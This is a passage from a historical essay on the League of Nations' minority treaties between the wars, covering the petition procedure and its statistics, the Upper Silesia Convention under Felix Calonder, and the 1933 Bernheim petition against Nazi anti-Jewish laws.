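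Minorities could set up and run schools, charities and religious institutions at their own expense. Where a "considerable proportion" of the nationals in a town or district spoke a language other than Polish, Poland had to provide primary teaching in that language, though it could make Polish a compulsory subject. Minorities in such places were also to have a fair share of any public money spent on education, religion or charity. The treaty did not define "considerable proportion". According to the United Nations study, each state bound by such a treaty set the figure in its own laws, and the League could review it.

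Articles 10 and 11 concerned only the Jews. Local Jewish committees would distribute their schools' share of public money and manage the schools, under general state control. Jews would not have to break their Sabbath or suffer for refusing to go to court on a Saturday, and Poland declared that it would not hold elections on that day. Wolf's delegation also wanted a right to trade and work on Sundays, since a shopkeeper who kept the Sabbath and had to close on Sunday lost two days a week. The powers refused because their own laws did not go that far. They also rejected a request from Polish Jews, passed on by Paderewski, to make Yiddish an auxiliary language in Jewish primary schools. They were willing to let teachers teach in Yiddish but not to have it taught as a subject.

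Under Article 1, Poland recognized Articles 2 to 8 as fundamental laws that no other law, regulation or official action could override. A Polish court could in principle apply them against the government. The Jewish articles and the duties that cost public money lacked this domestic protection and depended on the League alone.

### Article 12

Article 12 contained the guarantee. In its opening clause Poland agreed that the preceding articles, so far as they affected members of racial, religious or linguistic minorities, were "obligations of international concern". A government could normally answer complaints about its treatment of its own citizens by calling them a domestic matter, but Poland gave up that answer for minorities only. An ethnic Pole whose newspaper the government closed could not rely on the League, even though many of the same articles protected him.

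The treaty placed these articles under the League's guarantee, and Poland could change them only with the consent of a majority of the Council. An earlier draft had required the consent of "the League of Nations", but the committee changed this to meet Poland's objections. The five great powers that signed also promised not to withhold their consent from a change that the majority had approved, so no single power could block a relaxation of the treaty. Action against Poland normally required a unanimous Council, on which Poland would sit while the matter was considered. On paper, the Council could therefore loosen Poland's obligations more easily than it could enforce them.

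The next clause let any Council member raise a breach or the danger of one, and the Council could then take whatever action it thought proper. The power to act on a danger mattered because keeping a school open is easier than reopening it.

The last clause of Article 12 offered a way around the need for unanimity. If a Council member or one of the five powers disagreed with Poland about the law or the facts, the disagreement counted as an international dispute, and Poland consented in advance to let that state take it to the Permanent Court of International Justice. The Court's decision was final and had the same force as an arbitration award under the Covenant. The Delegation of the Jews of the British Empire saw the value of this at once, since one determined government would be enough. But a government still had to decide that protecting a minority in Poland was worth a dispute with Poland,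 so the Delegation's report was wrong to describe the machinery as "complete" and able to deal "automatically" with violations.

### Benefits without legal standing

The Jewish memorial of February 21, 1919 had asked for a procedure that did not depend on governments. A sentence added at the suggestion of the Alliance Israélite, the main French Jewish organization, would have let any persons or communities harmed by a breach complain to the League's executive body and seek its protection. The Committee on New States left this out. In June it used the omission to reassure Paderewski, pointing out that cases would come to the Court from a state on the Council and "not by the direct appeal of the Minorities".

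Under the conventional legal reasoning of the time, Poland owed its treaty obligations to the other governments that had signed, and a state that made a declaration owed its obligations to the League. The minorities benefited but, according to the United Nations study, had no legal claim of their own on the state. The powers probably also had a political reason for not giving them one. A minority that could sue its government would need an organization to act for it, and the powers did not want to create a state within the state. Clemenceau assured Paderewski that the treaty did not recognize the Jews as a separate political community. The treaty accordingly gave most rights to individual members of minorities, though Article 9 promised the minorities themselves a fair share of public funds and Article 10 gave Jewish communities a role in running their schools.

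The Council confirmed this position in October 1920 by adopting a report by the Italian delegate Tommaso Tittoni that treated petitions only as information. Tittoni described the Council members' power to raise breaches as "in a way, a right and a duty", but members faced no penalty for neglecting it.

### From one treaty to seventeen bound states and territories

The powers used the Polish treaty as a model for treaties with their other allies and put similar clauses into the peace treaties with the defeated states. In December 1920 the League's Assembly asked that Albania and the Baltic and Caucasian states accept the same principles if they joined, so admission to the League now provided the leverage that recognition had in 1878. Seventeen states and territories were bound by such obligations, according to the United Nations study.

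| Instrument | Bound states and territories |
|---|---|
| Treaties with allied states | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Romania (1919); Greece (1920) |
| Peace treaties with defeated states | Austria, Bulgaria (1919); Hungary (1920); Turkey (1923) |
| Declarations to the Council | Finland, for the Åland Islands only, and Albania (1921); Lithuania (1922); Latvia, Estonia (1923); Iraq (1932) |
| Conventions with Poland | Free City of Danzig (1920); Germany, for Upper Silesia only (1922) |

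The drafters adapted the model to local conditions. Czechoslovakia promised self-government to the Ruthenians south of the Carpathians. Albania, Greece and Yugoslavia agreed to let Muslims follow Islamic custom in family law. Romania had to accept an extra article under which Jews living in the country who had no other nationality became Romanian nationals at once, without applications or acts of parliament. Romania and Yugoslavia refused to sign their treaties until December 1919.

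Germany was the only great power with minority-protection obligations, and these covered part of one province for fifteen years. Britain, France and Italy accepted none, although Italy had just acquired large German- and Slav-speaking districts from Austria.

### The argument over unequal obligations

The smaller states had attacked this inequality before any of them signed, as the U.S. State Department's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 8, Plenary Session of May 31, 1919* (1919) records. Brătianu said that Romania would accept any rules that every League member accepted for its own territory, but no special regime. He could not see why Romania and Serbia should be treated differently from Italy in identical circumstances. Paderewski likewise offered Poland's minorities whatever rights the League thought desirable for all its members. This was an early form of generalization, the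 proposal that every state should accept minority obligations. Poland campaigned for it again in the 1930s.

Brătianu also thought that outside protection would do harm. Minorities would owe their liberties to foreigners and feel no gratitude to their own state, and the country would end up with two classes of citizens, one of them looking abroad for help. He recalled that Russia had intervened in Turkey on behalf of Christians and that this had led to Turkey's dissolution. Even if the present leaders of the great powers meant well, their successors might use the same rights to serve their own interests.

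Clemenceau replied that nobody wanted to humiliate Romania, but that countries had different histories with their minorities. He said that the League, not foreign governments, would exercise control. Brătianu pointed out that the draft in front of them gave that role to the great powers, and Clemenceau had to admit this.

Wilson's fuller answer was that Romania and Serbia were asking the powers to approve large territorial gains won by a common victory, and expected the powers to defend the new borders. He argued that mistreated minorities were among the most likely causes of another war, so a guarantor was entitled to insist on conditions before taking on the risk.

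This was a reasonable argument for imposing obligations on states that had gained land, but it did not explain why Italy escaped them. Italy was one of the guaranteeing powers, and nobody could make it sign. Brătianu could safely offer to accept a universal rule because the powers had already dropped religious liberty from the Covenant. No such rule was going to exist, and the realistic alternative to unequal protection in 1919 was no protection.

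Wilson's case also depended on the guarantors being available when needed. He told the conference that the smaller states expected the United States to send "her armies and her navies" if anyone broke the settlement. He submitted the Polish treaty to the Senate that August, but the Senate never considered it.

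## Petitions to the League and the Committees of Three, 1920 to 1939

The minority treaties let members of the League Council raise breaches but included no procedure for informing them of breaches. The Council created one through a series of resolutions on petitions between 1920 and 1929, under which three of its members examined each admissible petition in private. Stone (1932), in *Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties*, found it remarkable that this procedure was absent from the treaties, since the League's guarantee could hardly have had any substance without it.

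### Why governments preferred petitions

Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, told the Council on October 22, 1920, that to protect a minority, one of its members would have to take on the duty of accusing another state of breaking its word. According to the United Nations study of 1947, most governments would have been extremely reluctant to do this.

Paul Hymans of Belgium proposed a solution the next day, and the Council adopted it on October 25. The accusation would come from a petition, and the president of the Council and two colleagues he chose would decide whether the matter deserved the Council's attention, so no government had to act as sole accuser.

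Only individual Council members had the right to raise a breach, so the Council's lawyers kept the word "committee" out of the resolution. In theory, three governments were only considering whether any of them should use that right. Poland unsuccessfully challenged the practice before the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1923.

A Council member could still have started a case without a petition, but according to the United Nations study, none ever did. However, *Role mateřských států v systému meziválečné ochrany národnostních menšin* (Scheu 2018), a Czech article on the role of kin states, reports that Germany made three complaints between 1929 and 1932, all on behalf of German minorities. Both accounts can be right only if Germany was taking up grievances that petitioners had already sent to the League.

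### The five tests

Members of a minority, organizations, and governments without a Council seat could all petition. Petitions went to the Minorities Section of the League's Secretariat. Erik Colban, a Norwegian diplomat, ran the Section for most of the 1920s, and Pablo de Azcárate, a Spaniard, later took over. Their staff came from countries as far apart as Ireland, Colombia and Iran, according to Shinohara's *The League of Nations and the Minorities Issue* (2015).

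The Secretary-General then applied five tests, which the Council had set on September 5, 1923. A petition had to concern the protection of minorities under the treaties, avoid violent language, and contain something that no other recent petition had raised. It could not ask for the minority's political separation from the state or come from an anonymous or unreliable source.

The Council did not define "violent language". The anthropologist Jane Cowan, in Allegra Laboratory's *Essential Readings #ErkkoLecture*, calls the phrase a puzzle. Petitioners had to accuse a government of breaking a treaty without insulting it, and those with the worst experiences probably found this hardest. *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities*, a paper based on the League's archives, reports that the Secretariat constantly dismissed petitions from Macedonian organizations on the grounds of violent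 language. When a union of Macedonian emigrants in Bulgaria petitioned in March 1927, the Persian member of the Minorities Section defended the petition's tone.

The tests were generous in one respect, because petitioners did not have to go to their own country's courts first. Scheu contrasts this with the European Court of Human Rights, which rejects about 90 percent of applications, most often because the applicant has not exhausted domestic remedies. The League admitted 58 percent of the petitions it received between 1929 and 1939.

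An accused state could contest a petition's admission before the president of the Council and could insist that the full Council consider the objection. Governments had two petitions thrown out this way in the early 1930s. A petitioner whose complaint failed the admissibility tests could only write a new one, and until 1929 the Secretariat had no duty to tell petitioners that they had failed.

If a petition passed, the Secretariat sent it to the government concerned, which had three weeks to say whether it would comment and two months to do so. The president could grant more time. At first the petition and the reply went to every member of the League, which put some pressure on a state that cared about its reputation. From 1923 the Council sent them only to its own members, unless the accused state asked for wider circulation or the Council voted for it. The process was rarely quick. *Minorities*,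 an inventory of League files, lists a petition about the Jews of Czechoslovakia that Alfred Wertheimer sent on September 13, 1933. A committee examined it the following year.

### Inside a Committee of Three

Each case had its own committee, although petitions about the same events shared one. On June 10, 1925, the Council barred from committees the accused state, its neighbors, and any kin state, meaning one whose majority belonged to the same people as the petitioners. Germany, which was about to join the League, protested that kin states knew the facts best and that France was hardly impartial toward its friend Poland. The rule made it harder for a kin state to exploit a complaint, but it left the decision to governments with little reason to press a complaint.

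Committee members had the petition, the government's reply and usually a short analysis by the Minorities Section. If they wanted more facts, they asked the government. Its representatives sometimes explained their case to the committee in person, but no petitioner ever did. No committee investigated on the spot or sent anyone to do so. The committees met in private and kept no minutes. Before 1929 petitioners received no formal notice of the result, though officials occasionally told them something orally.

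A committee could shelve the case, refer it to the Council or look for a settlement. It was not a court, and it weighed the importance of the matter, the government's tolerance and the minority's loyalty as well as the law. The League's Assembly had encouraged this attention to loyalty in 1922, when it declared that minorities had a duty to cooperate as loyal citizens and suggested that the Secretariat collect information on whether they did.

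Three Council members reported in 1929 that in most cases the committee did not know enough either to shelve the petition or to refer it. In those cases it had the Minorities Section negotiate informally with the government. No Council resolution provided for this, but it became the committees' main method. A government might reopen a school or compensate a landowner, and the committee would close the case without any public finding that the government had broken the treaty.

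The German minority's petitions about Czechoslovakia's land reform show how much the committee relied on the government's own account. The petitioners complained that the reform discriminated against Germans. The government answered that it applied to all citizens alike, and that many large landowners were German only because of injustices to the Czech nobility after 1620. Early in 1923 the committee accepted most of the government's answer. Albania later defended closing its private schools with a similar argument about equal treatment, but the Permanent Court rejected it. The Czechoslovak government may have had the better case, but the committee could not check whether officials were singling out German estates.

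Azcárate recalled that members of the Minorities Section sometimes spent half the year away from Geneva. Their trips were closer to diplomacy than to investigation. When Azcárate went to Subcarpathian Ruthenia to look into the self-government that Czechoslovakia had promised there, only Czechoslovak officials accompanied him, and he refused to meet local minority organizations. Colban later said that on such visits he tried to behave like an official of the country he was visiting, because this made it easier to persuade its government to compromise. He was on friendly terms with Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister. The League's officials never had such good relations with Hungarian politicians, who spoke for several of the complaining minorities.

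Kin states got around their exclusion by helping to draft petitions, carrying them to Geneva and passing on confidential news about their progress. In 1924 Hungary's representative at the League warned his government that petitioners must not reveal in their letters how much the government had told them. Minorities without a kin state, such as Czechoslovakia's Ruthenians, had no such help. Jewish organizations partly made up for this by lobbying internationally.

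### Before the Council

A committee that failed to get a settlement could put the case on the Council's agenda. The documents then became public and the Council debated the case in open session. One Council member, the rapporteur, handled all minority questions, usually for several years, and spent much of his time trying to talk the accused government into an acceptable solution.

The accused state could block any resolution, so the Council could criticize the state, usually very mildly, but could not order it to do anything. The petitioners could follow the debate but not speak. If the government then failed to do what it had agreed to, they could petition again. The League Secretariat's *Ten Years of World Co-operation* (1930) explains that the Council had always considered itself "an organ of conciliation" and had settled every minority case by agreement with the government concerned.

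### Germany's challenge and the reforms of 1929

Germany joined the League in 1926 with a permanent seat on the Council. Its foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, had won domestic support for membership partly by arguing that Germany could then do more for Germans abroad. *Defender of Minorities* (1972), by the historian Carole Fink, attributes this policy of helping Germans abroad to a mixture of hopes for new borders, ethnic arrogance and humanitarian concern for people whom Germany had lost. Shinohara likewise describes the German minority in Polish Upper Silesia as a possible means of regaining territory without force.

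The German minority in Polish Upper Silesia had a special right to petition the Council directly, and on December 15, 1928, the Council had nine of its petitions to discuss, on matters as small as individual schools and transfers of property. August Zaleski, Poland's foreign minister, complained that the main German organization in the region appealed to the League without looking for solutions at home, kept up illegal contacts abroad and wasted the Council's time with trivial cases. He added that the region's economy was growing and that about 20,500 children there were learning German. Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister, banged the table and asked whether Zaleski wanted to start a war of words with Germany. He argued that it was natural for the organization's leader to feel attached to his old homeland.

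At the same meeting the Canadian delegate, Raoul Dandurand, announced that he would propose a reform. In March 1929 he asked the Council to replace the temporary committees with a permanent one, whose reports the Council would discuss in public. Stresemann went further, arguing that the League should supervise the condition of minorities continuously instead of waiting for complaints, and that a standing committee should collect information and report at fixed intervals. He also rejected the idea that minorities would or should eventually disappear into the majority. The Brazilian delegate, Afrânio de Mello Franco, had suggested something close to that idea in 1925, when he told the Council that the treaties were meant to prepare the way for "complete national unity".

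The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, defended the Committees of Three, which he thought did slow and thankless work well. He feared that states would use minorities to change borders. August Zaleski of Poland thought that the states bound by the treaties should have the most say in any reform. Aristide Briand of France hoped that minorities could keep their language and traditions, like a small family within a larger one.

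Fifteen governments sent in their views. The Council failed to agree on the extent of the League's guarantee, and on June 13, 1929, it adopted only changes in procedure. The Secretariat would now tell petitioners if it had rejected their petitions. A committee could have five members in exceptional cases and could meet between Council sessions. It had to send the other Council members a letter explaining why it had closed a case, and it was to consider publishing the result with the accused government's consent. The Secretariat would also publish statistics every year.

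The reforms made the committees more answerable to the rest of the Council, but the accused government could still keep the outcome of a case from the public. The origin of petitions also remained confidential. In February 1932 a member of the UK Parliament asked which minorities had sent the 73 petitions that the League admitted in 1930–31. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, replied that the rules did not allow him to say, although Britain sat on the Council (UK Parliament, 1932).

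### How many petitions, and what became of them

The United Nations study prints the annual statistics that the Secretariat published after the reform. Each year runs from June to May.

| Year | Received | Inadmissible | Admitted | Concluded by committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 131 | 73 | 32 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 21 | 80 | 48 |
| 1932–33 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 37 |
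| 1933–34 | 68 | 18 | 50 | 46 |
| 1934–35 | 46 | 9 | 35 | 37 |
| 1935–36 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 51 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 1938–39 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 585 | 245 | 338 | 298 |

The two petitions missing from the total for 1934–35 were probably withdrawn. The committees left at least 40 admitted petitions unfinished.

Poland, the subject of more petitions than any other state, stopped cooperating with the procedure in 1934, and petitioners had less and less reason to expect help from Geneva, so the fall in petitions after that year does not mean that minorities had fewer grievances. *Administrative Commissions and Minorities Section*, another inventory of League files, lists a petition that a committee in Paris sent on behalf of Austria's Jews on March 28, 1938, about two weeks after Germany annexed the country. In the twelve months to May 1938, the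 committees finished work on only two petitions from all countries.

Petitions from the earlier years are harder to count, because the League published no annual figures. In 1930 the Secretariat put the total since 1921 at 350, about half of them inadmissible. Scheu cites a later count of 149 admissible and 306 inadmissible petitions for 1920 to 1929, and an estimate of about 900 for the whole period to 1940, of which some 500 were admissible. Shinohara gives a much lower total of 473 for 1921 to 1938, including 203 about Poland and 73 about Romania. This total probably covers only admitted petitions, since 149 were admitted before the reform and 338 afterwards, making 487, which is close to 473.

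The figures for cases that reached the Council are more confusing. The source for the estimate of 900 petitions also gives a figure of only 16 that went to the Council in twenty years. But Eden, by then foreign secretary, told the UK Parliament in July 1937 that 16 petitions from 1932 to 1936 alone had reached the Council's agenda. Some counts may include petitions from Upper Silesia while others leave them out. In April 1931 Arthur Henderson, then foreign secretary, told the UK Parliament (1931) that the Council had decided eight petitions under the ordinary procedure, and he listed 32 from Upper Silesia separately.

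Eden's answer is the most useful of these sources because it also covers results. The League had admitted 122 petitions in those five years, not counting supplementary ones, and 17 were still pending. It had closed about two-thirds of the 105 decided cases because nobody had established a breach. In the other 35 or so, the petitioners had received "some form of satisfaction", though Eden did not say how much or whether they agreed.

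### Did quiet bargaining protect anyone?

Azcárate wrote in his 1945 memoir that the system's purpose was purely political. The League wanted to stop the mistreatment of minorities from causing quarrels between states, and relieving their suffering was not an end in itself. He thought that critics judged the system by the wrong standard. By his standard, a private deal that kept Germany and Poland from arguing in public was a success even if the minority gained little from it.

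The United Nations study goes further, finding that no state subjected its minorities to a regime of persecution and that governments on the whole respected their rights. In its account, public condemnation would have offended national pride and supplied propaganda to people who wanted to redraw the borders, whereas discreet pressure prevented serious abuses by reminding governments that the Council was watching. Yet the study concludes that the procedure "did not play the leading part", and gives more credit to the great powers' influence in the 1920s and to liberal government in countries such as Czechoslovakia. Its support for Azcárate is also not fully independent, because it draws on his memoir to describe how the procedure worked.

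Later historians have been more critical. Fink argues in *Minority Rights as an International Question* (2000) that the League's cautious, political approach neither protected minorities nor satisfied the governments that ruled them. Scheu argues that the close contacts between Geneva and the accused governments plainly favored those governments, though he finds the League's distrust of kin states understandable. Hilpold (2013), whose argument Scheu summarizes, defends the system as a great experiment. He attributes its poor reputation partly to confusion between Stresemann's fairly constructive policy and what Germany did after 1933.

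The dispute is hard to settle because the committees worked in secret and left almost no public trace of whether they had persuaded governments to drop harsh measures. Few cases reached the Council, which could mean that governments gave way because they feared a public debate or that the committees shelved cases to avoid one.

The incentives support the critics' view. An accused state had a veto, so it normally had nothing worse to fear from the Council than embarrassment, and private settlements removed even that risk. In the terms of the earlier model, a government caught breaking its promise could often reduce its penalty (*s*) to roughly the burden of putting the matter right. Such bargaining could get a particular school reopened, but it gave the government little reason not to close another.

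The committees had a reasonable case for negotiating in private, because many governments would have conceded less in public. But they relied heavily on the accused government for their facts. In 1921 Gilbert Murray, an Oxford scholar who represented South Africa, proposed that the League hold inquiries on the spot. The League's members rejected the proposal, although they could have held inquiries and still kept the negotiations secret.

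## Upper Silesia, 1922 to 1937: a guarantor on the spot

In 1922, a year after the League's members rejected on-the-spot inquiries, Germany and Poland accepted a similar arrangement in Upper Silesia, an industrial region they had just divided. Felix Calonder, a former president of Switzerland, lived there for fifteen years and heard complaints from minorities on both sides of the new border. In the arrangement's last years, Nazi Germany suspended its anti-Jewish laws in its part of the region.

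### The plebiscite and the partition

Most Upper Silesians spoke Polish or a related Silesian dialect, but Prussia had ruled them since 1742. The Allies first planned to give the whole region to Poland. As Erpelding recounts in *Local International Adjudication*, Germany argued that it could not pay reparations without Upper Silesia. Britain agreed but France did not, so the Allies compromised on a plebiscite.

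On March 20, 1921, 59.6 percent of the voters chose Germany. They must have included many Polish-speakers. The Allies had meant to draw the border according to local results, but the votes in the towns and the industrial area did not allow a continuous line. An Allied commission and a committee of experts both failed to find one, so the Allies passed the problem to the League Council. Jean Monnet, the League's deputy secretary-general, supervised a plan that split the industrial area between Germany and Poland, and the Allies accepted it in October 1921.

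The new border cut through a single industrial economy, so the plan also required Germany and Poland to agree on how the region would function. Calonder chaired the negotiations and had a casting vote, which he never needed. On May 15, 1922, the two states signed the Geneva Convention, which was to last fifteen years. It had 606 articles, compared with 440 in the Treaty of Versailles, and dealt with matters from coal exports to the water supply; 37 of them covered minority schools.

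Much of the Convention's minority section came from the Polish treaty of 1919, but this time Germany and Poland both accepted the same duties. *Konwencja genewska z 1922 r. a niemieckie prześladowania antyżydowskie na Górnym Śląsku* (Czechowska, 2024) identifies reciprocity as the Convention's basic principle. Each state was bound to protect the minority on its own side of the border and was the kin state of a minority on the other side.

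### The Commission and the Tribunal

The Convention set up two international bodies in the region. One, the Arbitral Tribunal in the German town of Beuthen, heard individuals' claims and issued binding awards. It could even decide a person's nationality, which the European Union's Court of Justice still cannot do, as Conway points out in *The Arbitral Tribunal for Upper Silesia*.

The Mixed Commission sat in Katowice, on the Polish side. *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) describes the Commission's two German and two Polish members as political appointees who took instructions from their governments. Calonder was its neutral president for all fifteen years. The Commission could make binding decisions by majority vote in disputes between the two states, but minority complaints went to the president alone, because the negotiators hoped to limit interference by the governments.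 Calonder had asked for the power to issue "recommendations". Both governments feared this word might imply a duty to obey, so they let him give only "advisory opinions".

Minorities could also petition the League Council directly, and the Council had to consider their petitions in public even if no member had raised them. Many petitions concerned purely local matters, so in April 1929 Germany and Poland agreed that the Council could send minor cases back to the local authorities.

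### One complaint from start to finish

A publicly owned insurance company in Polish Upper Silesia dismissed several doctors because their Polish was not good enough. Under the Convention, people with such a complaint first had to seek redress from the local authorities, unless the case was urgent. They could then petition the Minorities Office run by the government on their side of the border. If the office could not satisfy them, it had to forward the petition to Calonder and explain the authorities' position to him.

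Petitioners did not need a lawyer, and most authorized a minority association to act for them. Calonder sent them the office's reply, took their response and nearly always held a hearing, at which the two sides often settled. Unlike the League's Committees of Three, he investigated on the spot and had witnesses testify under oath, and the local courts could punish people who refused to appear. The Commission's German and Polish members could attend and comment but had no vote on the opinion.

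The doctors' case ended in a formal opinion from Calonder, who found discrimination even though the company required good Polish of every doctor, whatever their nationality. He reasoned, much as the Permanent Court later did in the Albanian case, that a condition could look the same for everyone and still exclude a minority in practice. The Minorities Office had to pass his opinion to the authorities and report back to him on how they had settled the matter. The authorities were free to ignore the opinion, and a dissatisfied petitioner could then appeal to the Council.

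This took too long for someone facing violence, so Calonder built a fast procedure on another article, which let him alert a state's representative to any breach he learned of. He eventually persuaded the authorities on both sides to open criminal proceedings over every offense he reported.

### Who complained, and who obeyed

Germany and Poland brought only 18 disputes to the Commission in fifteen years, and just one, about coke imports, led to a resolution. Over the same period, Calonder received 2,283 petitions through the Minorities Offices and another 1,180 through the fast procedure. The German minority sent 1,613 of the petitions that came through the offices, the Polish minority 522 and the Jews of German Upper Silesia 148. *A Jewish “Nature Preserve”* (Karch, 2013) reports that more than 13,000 people complained in all, many of them in joint petitions against Polish school laws.

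Calonder thought that governments could bargain over economic disputes because these were about material interests, whereas minority disputes were about feelings. Georges Kaeckenbeeck, the Arbitral Tribunal's president, added that officials distrusted international bodies that did not respond to the pressures that worked at home. A government also had diplomats to take up a quarrel over cereals or coal, but a dismissed clerk had no comparable representative. Calonder let associations petition for people who lacked the knowledge, money or courage to do it themselves. Germany had only two months to challenge a new Polish land or labor law, so it filed many of its 16 complaints hastily, as a precaution, and later lost interest in them.

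The parties settled 1,929 of the 2,283 petitions, or about 84 percent. Calonder gave formal opinions on 127 and left 227 unresolved. His opinions were not binding, and Erpelding reports that the authorities rejected many of them. For instance, when Poland refused to supply minority schools with bilingual forms, Calonder held that gaps in the Convention should be filled in whatever way best met the minority's needs. Poland disagreed, and the case went to the Council, which chose to rely on Poland's goodwill.

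Calonder had more influence than the rejections suggest, because he normally issued opinions only in cases that nobody could settle. But the settlements may overstate his influence, since a petitioner who knew that the authorities could ignore a favorable opinion had good reason to accept a poor offer.

Many Poles also thought Calonder favored the Germans. He lived on the estate of a German aristocratic family whose head later led the main German minority association, but historians have not seriously questioned Calonder's impartiality. Kaeckenbeeck judged the system a partial success because it had made a difficult transition peaceful and legal. Marek Korowicz, a former head of the Polish Minorities Office, agreed that Calonder had often calmed relations but thought the system had failed to protect minorities.

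### The Bernheim petition

On March 31, 1933, two months after Adolf Hitler took power, a department store in Gleiwitz, in German Upper Silesia, advertised that its staff was now "judenfrei" (free of Jews). Franz Bernheim, one of the employees it dismissed, lost his job on April 30 and moved to Prague. Lawyers for the Comité des Délégations Juives, an international Jewish organization, had already outlined a petition to the League and needed someone from Upper Silesia to sign it, and Bernheim volunteered.

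Polish diplomats had been quietly promoting the same idea. On April 7 Anatol Mühlstein, a diplomat in Paris, suggested to the former French prime minister Paul Painlevé that someone petition the League under the Convention. He then sent Painlevé the Convention's text with the relevant articles marked. Czechowska found that Poland wanted to embarrass Germany but feared that open involvement would harm the campaign. She could not trace what came of Mühlstein's approach.

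Bernheim argued in his petition that Germany's laws of April 1933 broke the Convention, which promised all German nationals in the region equal civil and political rights, whatever their race, language or religion. The laws, which also applied in Upper Silesia, excluded "non-Aryans" from the civil service and restricted them in the legal profession. He asked the Council to declare the laws void there, restore the rights of the region's Jews and compensate the victims. According to *The Bernheim Petition*, a Jewish Virtual Library article by one of the men who submitted the petition, the wider aim was to get the world to condemn the persecution of Jews throughout Germany.

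The German foreign ministry had decided in April that Upper Silesia had no Jewish minority, only a Polish and a German one. But on May 26 the German delegate, Friedrich von Keller, told the Council that domestic laws could not affect Germany's international obligations. He said any breaches of the Convention must have happened because subordinate officials misread the law. This was hard to believe, because the officials were applying the new laws as written.

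On May 30 Seán Lester of the Irish Free State, the Council's rapporteur on minorities, proposed that Germany reinstate people who had lost their work and that Bernheim take his own case to the local bodies. Hansard (1933) records that von Keller refused to accept the report, arguing that Bernheim had no right to petition or to raise the general issue. He said Bernheim had lived in the region only briefly and was complaining about laws that did not affect him. The Council referred these objections to three jurists, who rejected them unanimously, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Legal Committee Overrides German Claims*.

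When the Council met again on June 6, von Keller said he still disagreed with the jurists but would not vote against their finding. He also promised that Germany would "rectify" measures incompatible with the Convention. The Council adopted Lester's report, with Germany and Italy abstaining, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. René Massigli, the French delegate, said the public would not be satisfied with a solution for Upper Silesia alone, but conceded that the Council had no legal power over the rest of Germany.

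### From promise to practice

Germany's promise changed little at first. When a British MP asked in late July what Germany had done, Anthony Eden replied that he had no information (Hansard). On September 30 Germany told the League that it had restored the Jews' rights. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *The Silesian Question* described a confidential German report that covered the government's instructions to its officials but not how Jews were being treated. Lester passed this report to the Council without the usual statement that he was satisfied.

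Most of the progress came from Calonder and the union of local Jewish communities. Bernheim obtained a settlement. Calonder handled another 47 petitions about dismissals of Jews. Sixteen petitions ended in reinstatement, 23 in other settlements and eight without a solution. On August 8, 1934, at Calonder's suggestion, the head of the provincial government proclaimed that special rules for "non-Aryans" had no force in the region. This applied to all laws and orders issued since April 1933, and to any issued later.

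The roughly 9,000 Jews in German Upper Silesia now had rights that Jews had lost elsewhere in Germany. *Reprieve* (Karch, 2018) describes Jewish doctors and officials who kept their jobs, and Jews who married non-Jews after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 had banned such marriages in the rest of the country. Kosher slaughter was legal, and the authorities stopped the distribution of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Some Jews moved to the region for its protections. In October 1936 Herbert Levy came from Breslau to study medicine in the mining town of Hindenburg. The authorities rejected him because he was Jewish, and he appealed under the Convention.

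Officials did not apply the rules consistently. Karch's notes mention Gustav Simon, a Jewish lawyer who had been disbarred in Breslau for alleged communist sympathies. When he applied to practice in Upper Silesia, the authorities turned him down and later arrested him. In 1935 the police admitted that they had approved a demonstration that the Jewish union had complained about. *Legal situation of the Jewish minority*, a comparison of Upper Silesia, the Saar and Danzig, concludes that Jews' frequent petitions to the League did little to stop them losing their rights. That is fair for the 1930s as a whole, but it undervalues the three years in which thousands of people in Upper Silesia could keep their professions.

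Jewish organizations hoped that Poland would seek to extend the Convention, but it expired on July 15, 1937. Before the end of the month, attackers struck Jewish shops and synagogues, and Germany introduced its antisemitic laws in the region. Adolf Eichmann, then an official in the Jewish department of the SS security service, had local Jewish leaders arrested and organized the registration of Jews. On August 2 the government stripped Bernheim of his citizenship.

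### Why a Nazi government complied

Karch's explanation is that Germany feared Polish retaliation. Breaking the Convention would give Poland an excuse to mistreat the Germans in Polish Upper Silesia, whose numbers historians put at 250,000 to 370,000. These Germans also owned most of the large factories and estates there. Hitler had publicly promised to defend the treaty rights of German minorities abroad, as the Institute for the Study of Minority Problems (1933) in Warsaw noted.

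Retaliation was illegal, since Calonder had ruled in disputes over theaters that each state had to keep its promises even if the other did not. But the threat was believable, and Poland did not have to care about Jews to carry it out. Polish officials had spent years trying to reduce the number of German schools and might have welcomed an excuse to close more. Unlike a distant guarantor, Poland would have had to sacrifice little to punish Germany. In the terms of the earlier model, its cost of acting (*c*) was very low, which made the chance of a penalty (*q*) high.

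The timing also supports Karch. Germany left the League in October 1933 but made its largest concession in August 1934. Poland stopped cooperating with the League on minorities that September, after which petitioners could no longer appeal to the Council, yet Germany kept to the concession, at least on paper, for almost three more years. If Germany had complied mainly out of fear of the Council, its compliance should have weakened. The Convention bound it to Poland throughout.

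Germany's weakness helps explain why it gave way in June 1933, when the new government had few friends and wanted to avoid a long debate about its treatment of Jews. But it does not explain why the exemption lasted. By early 1937 Germany had rearmed and sent troops back into the Rhineland, yet the anti-Jewish laws still did not apply in Upper Silesia.

Calonder turned a vague promise into a list of named people whom the authorities had to reinstate or compensate, and he made it difficult for Germany to break the Convention unnoticed. But governments had often ignored his opinions in the 1920s, so a local monitor was probably not enough without the threat of retaliation.

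The fixed end date made compliance easier, because Germany only had to postpone its policy in one small region. It should also have made the threat of retaliation less effective as July 1937 approached, since Poland too would soon be free of its obligations. There are some signs of this, such as a couple's complaint in April 1937 that officials had refused them a marriage license, which was still open when the Convention expired. But Germany did not abandon the exemption early, perhaps because it wanted Poland to go on protecting the German minority after the Convention ended.

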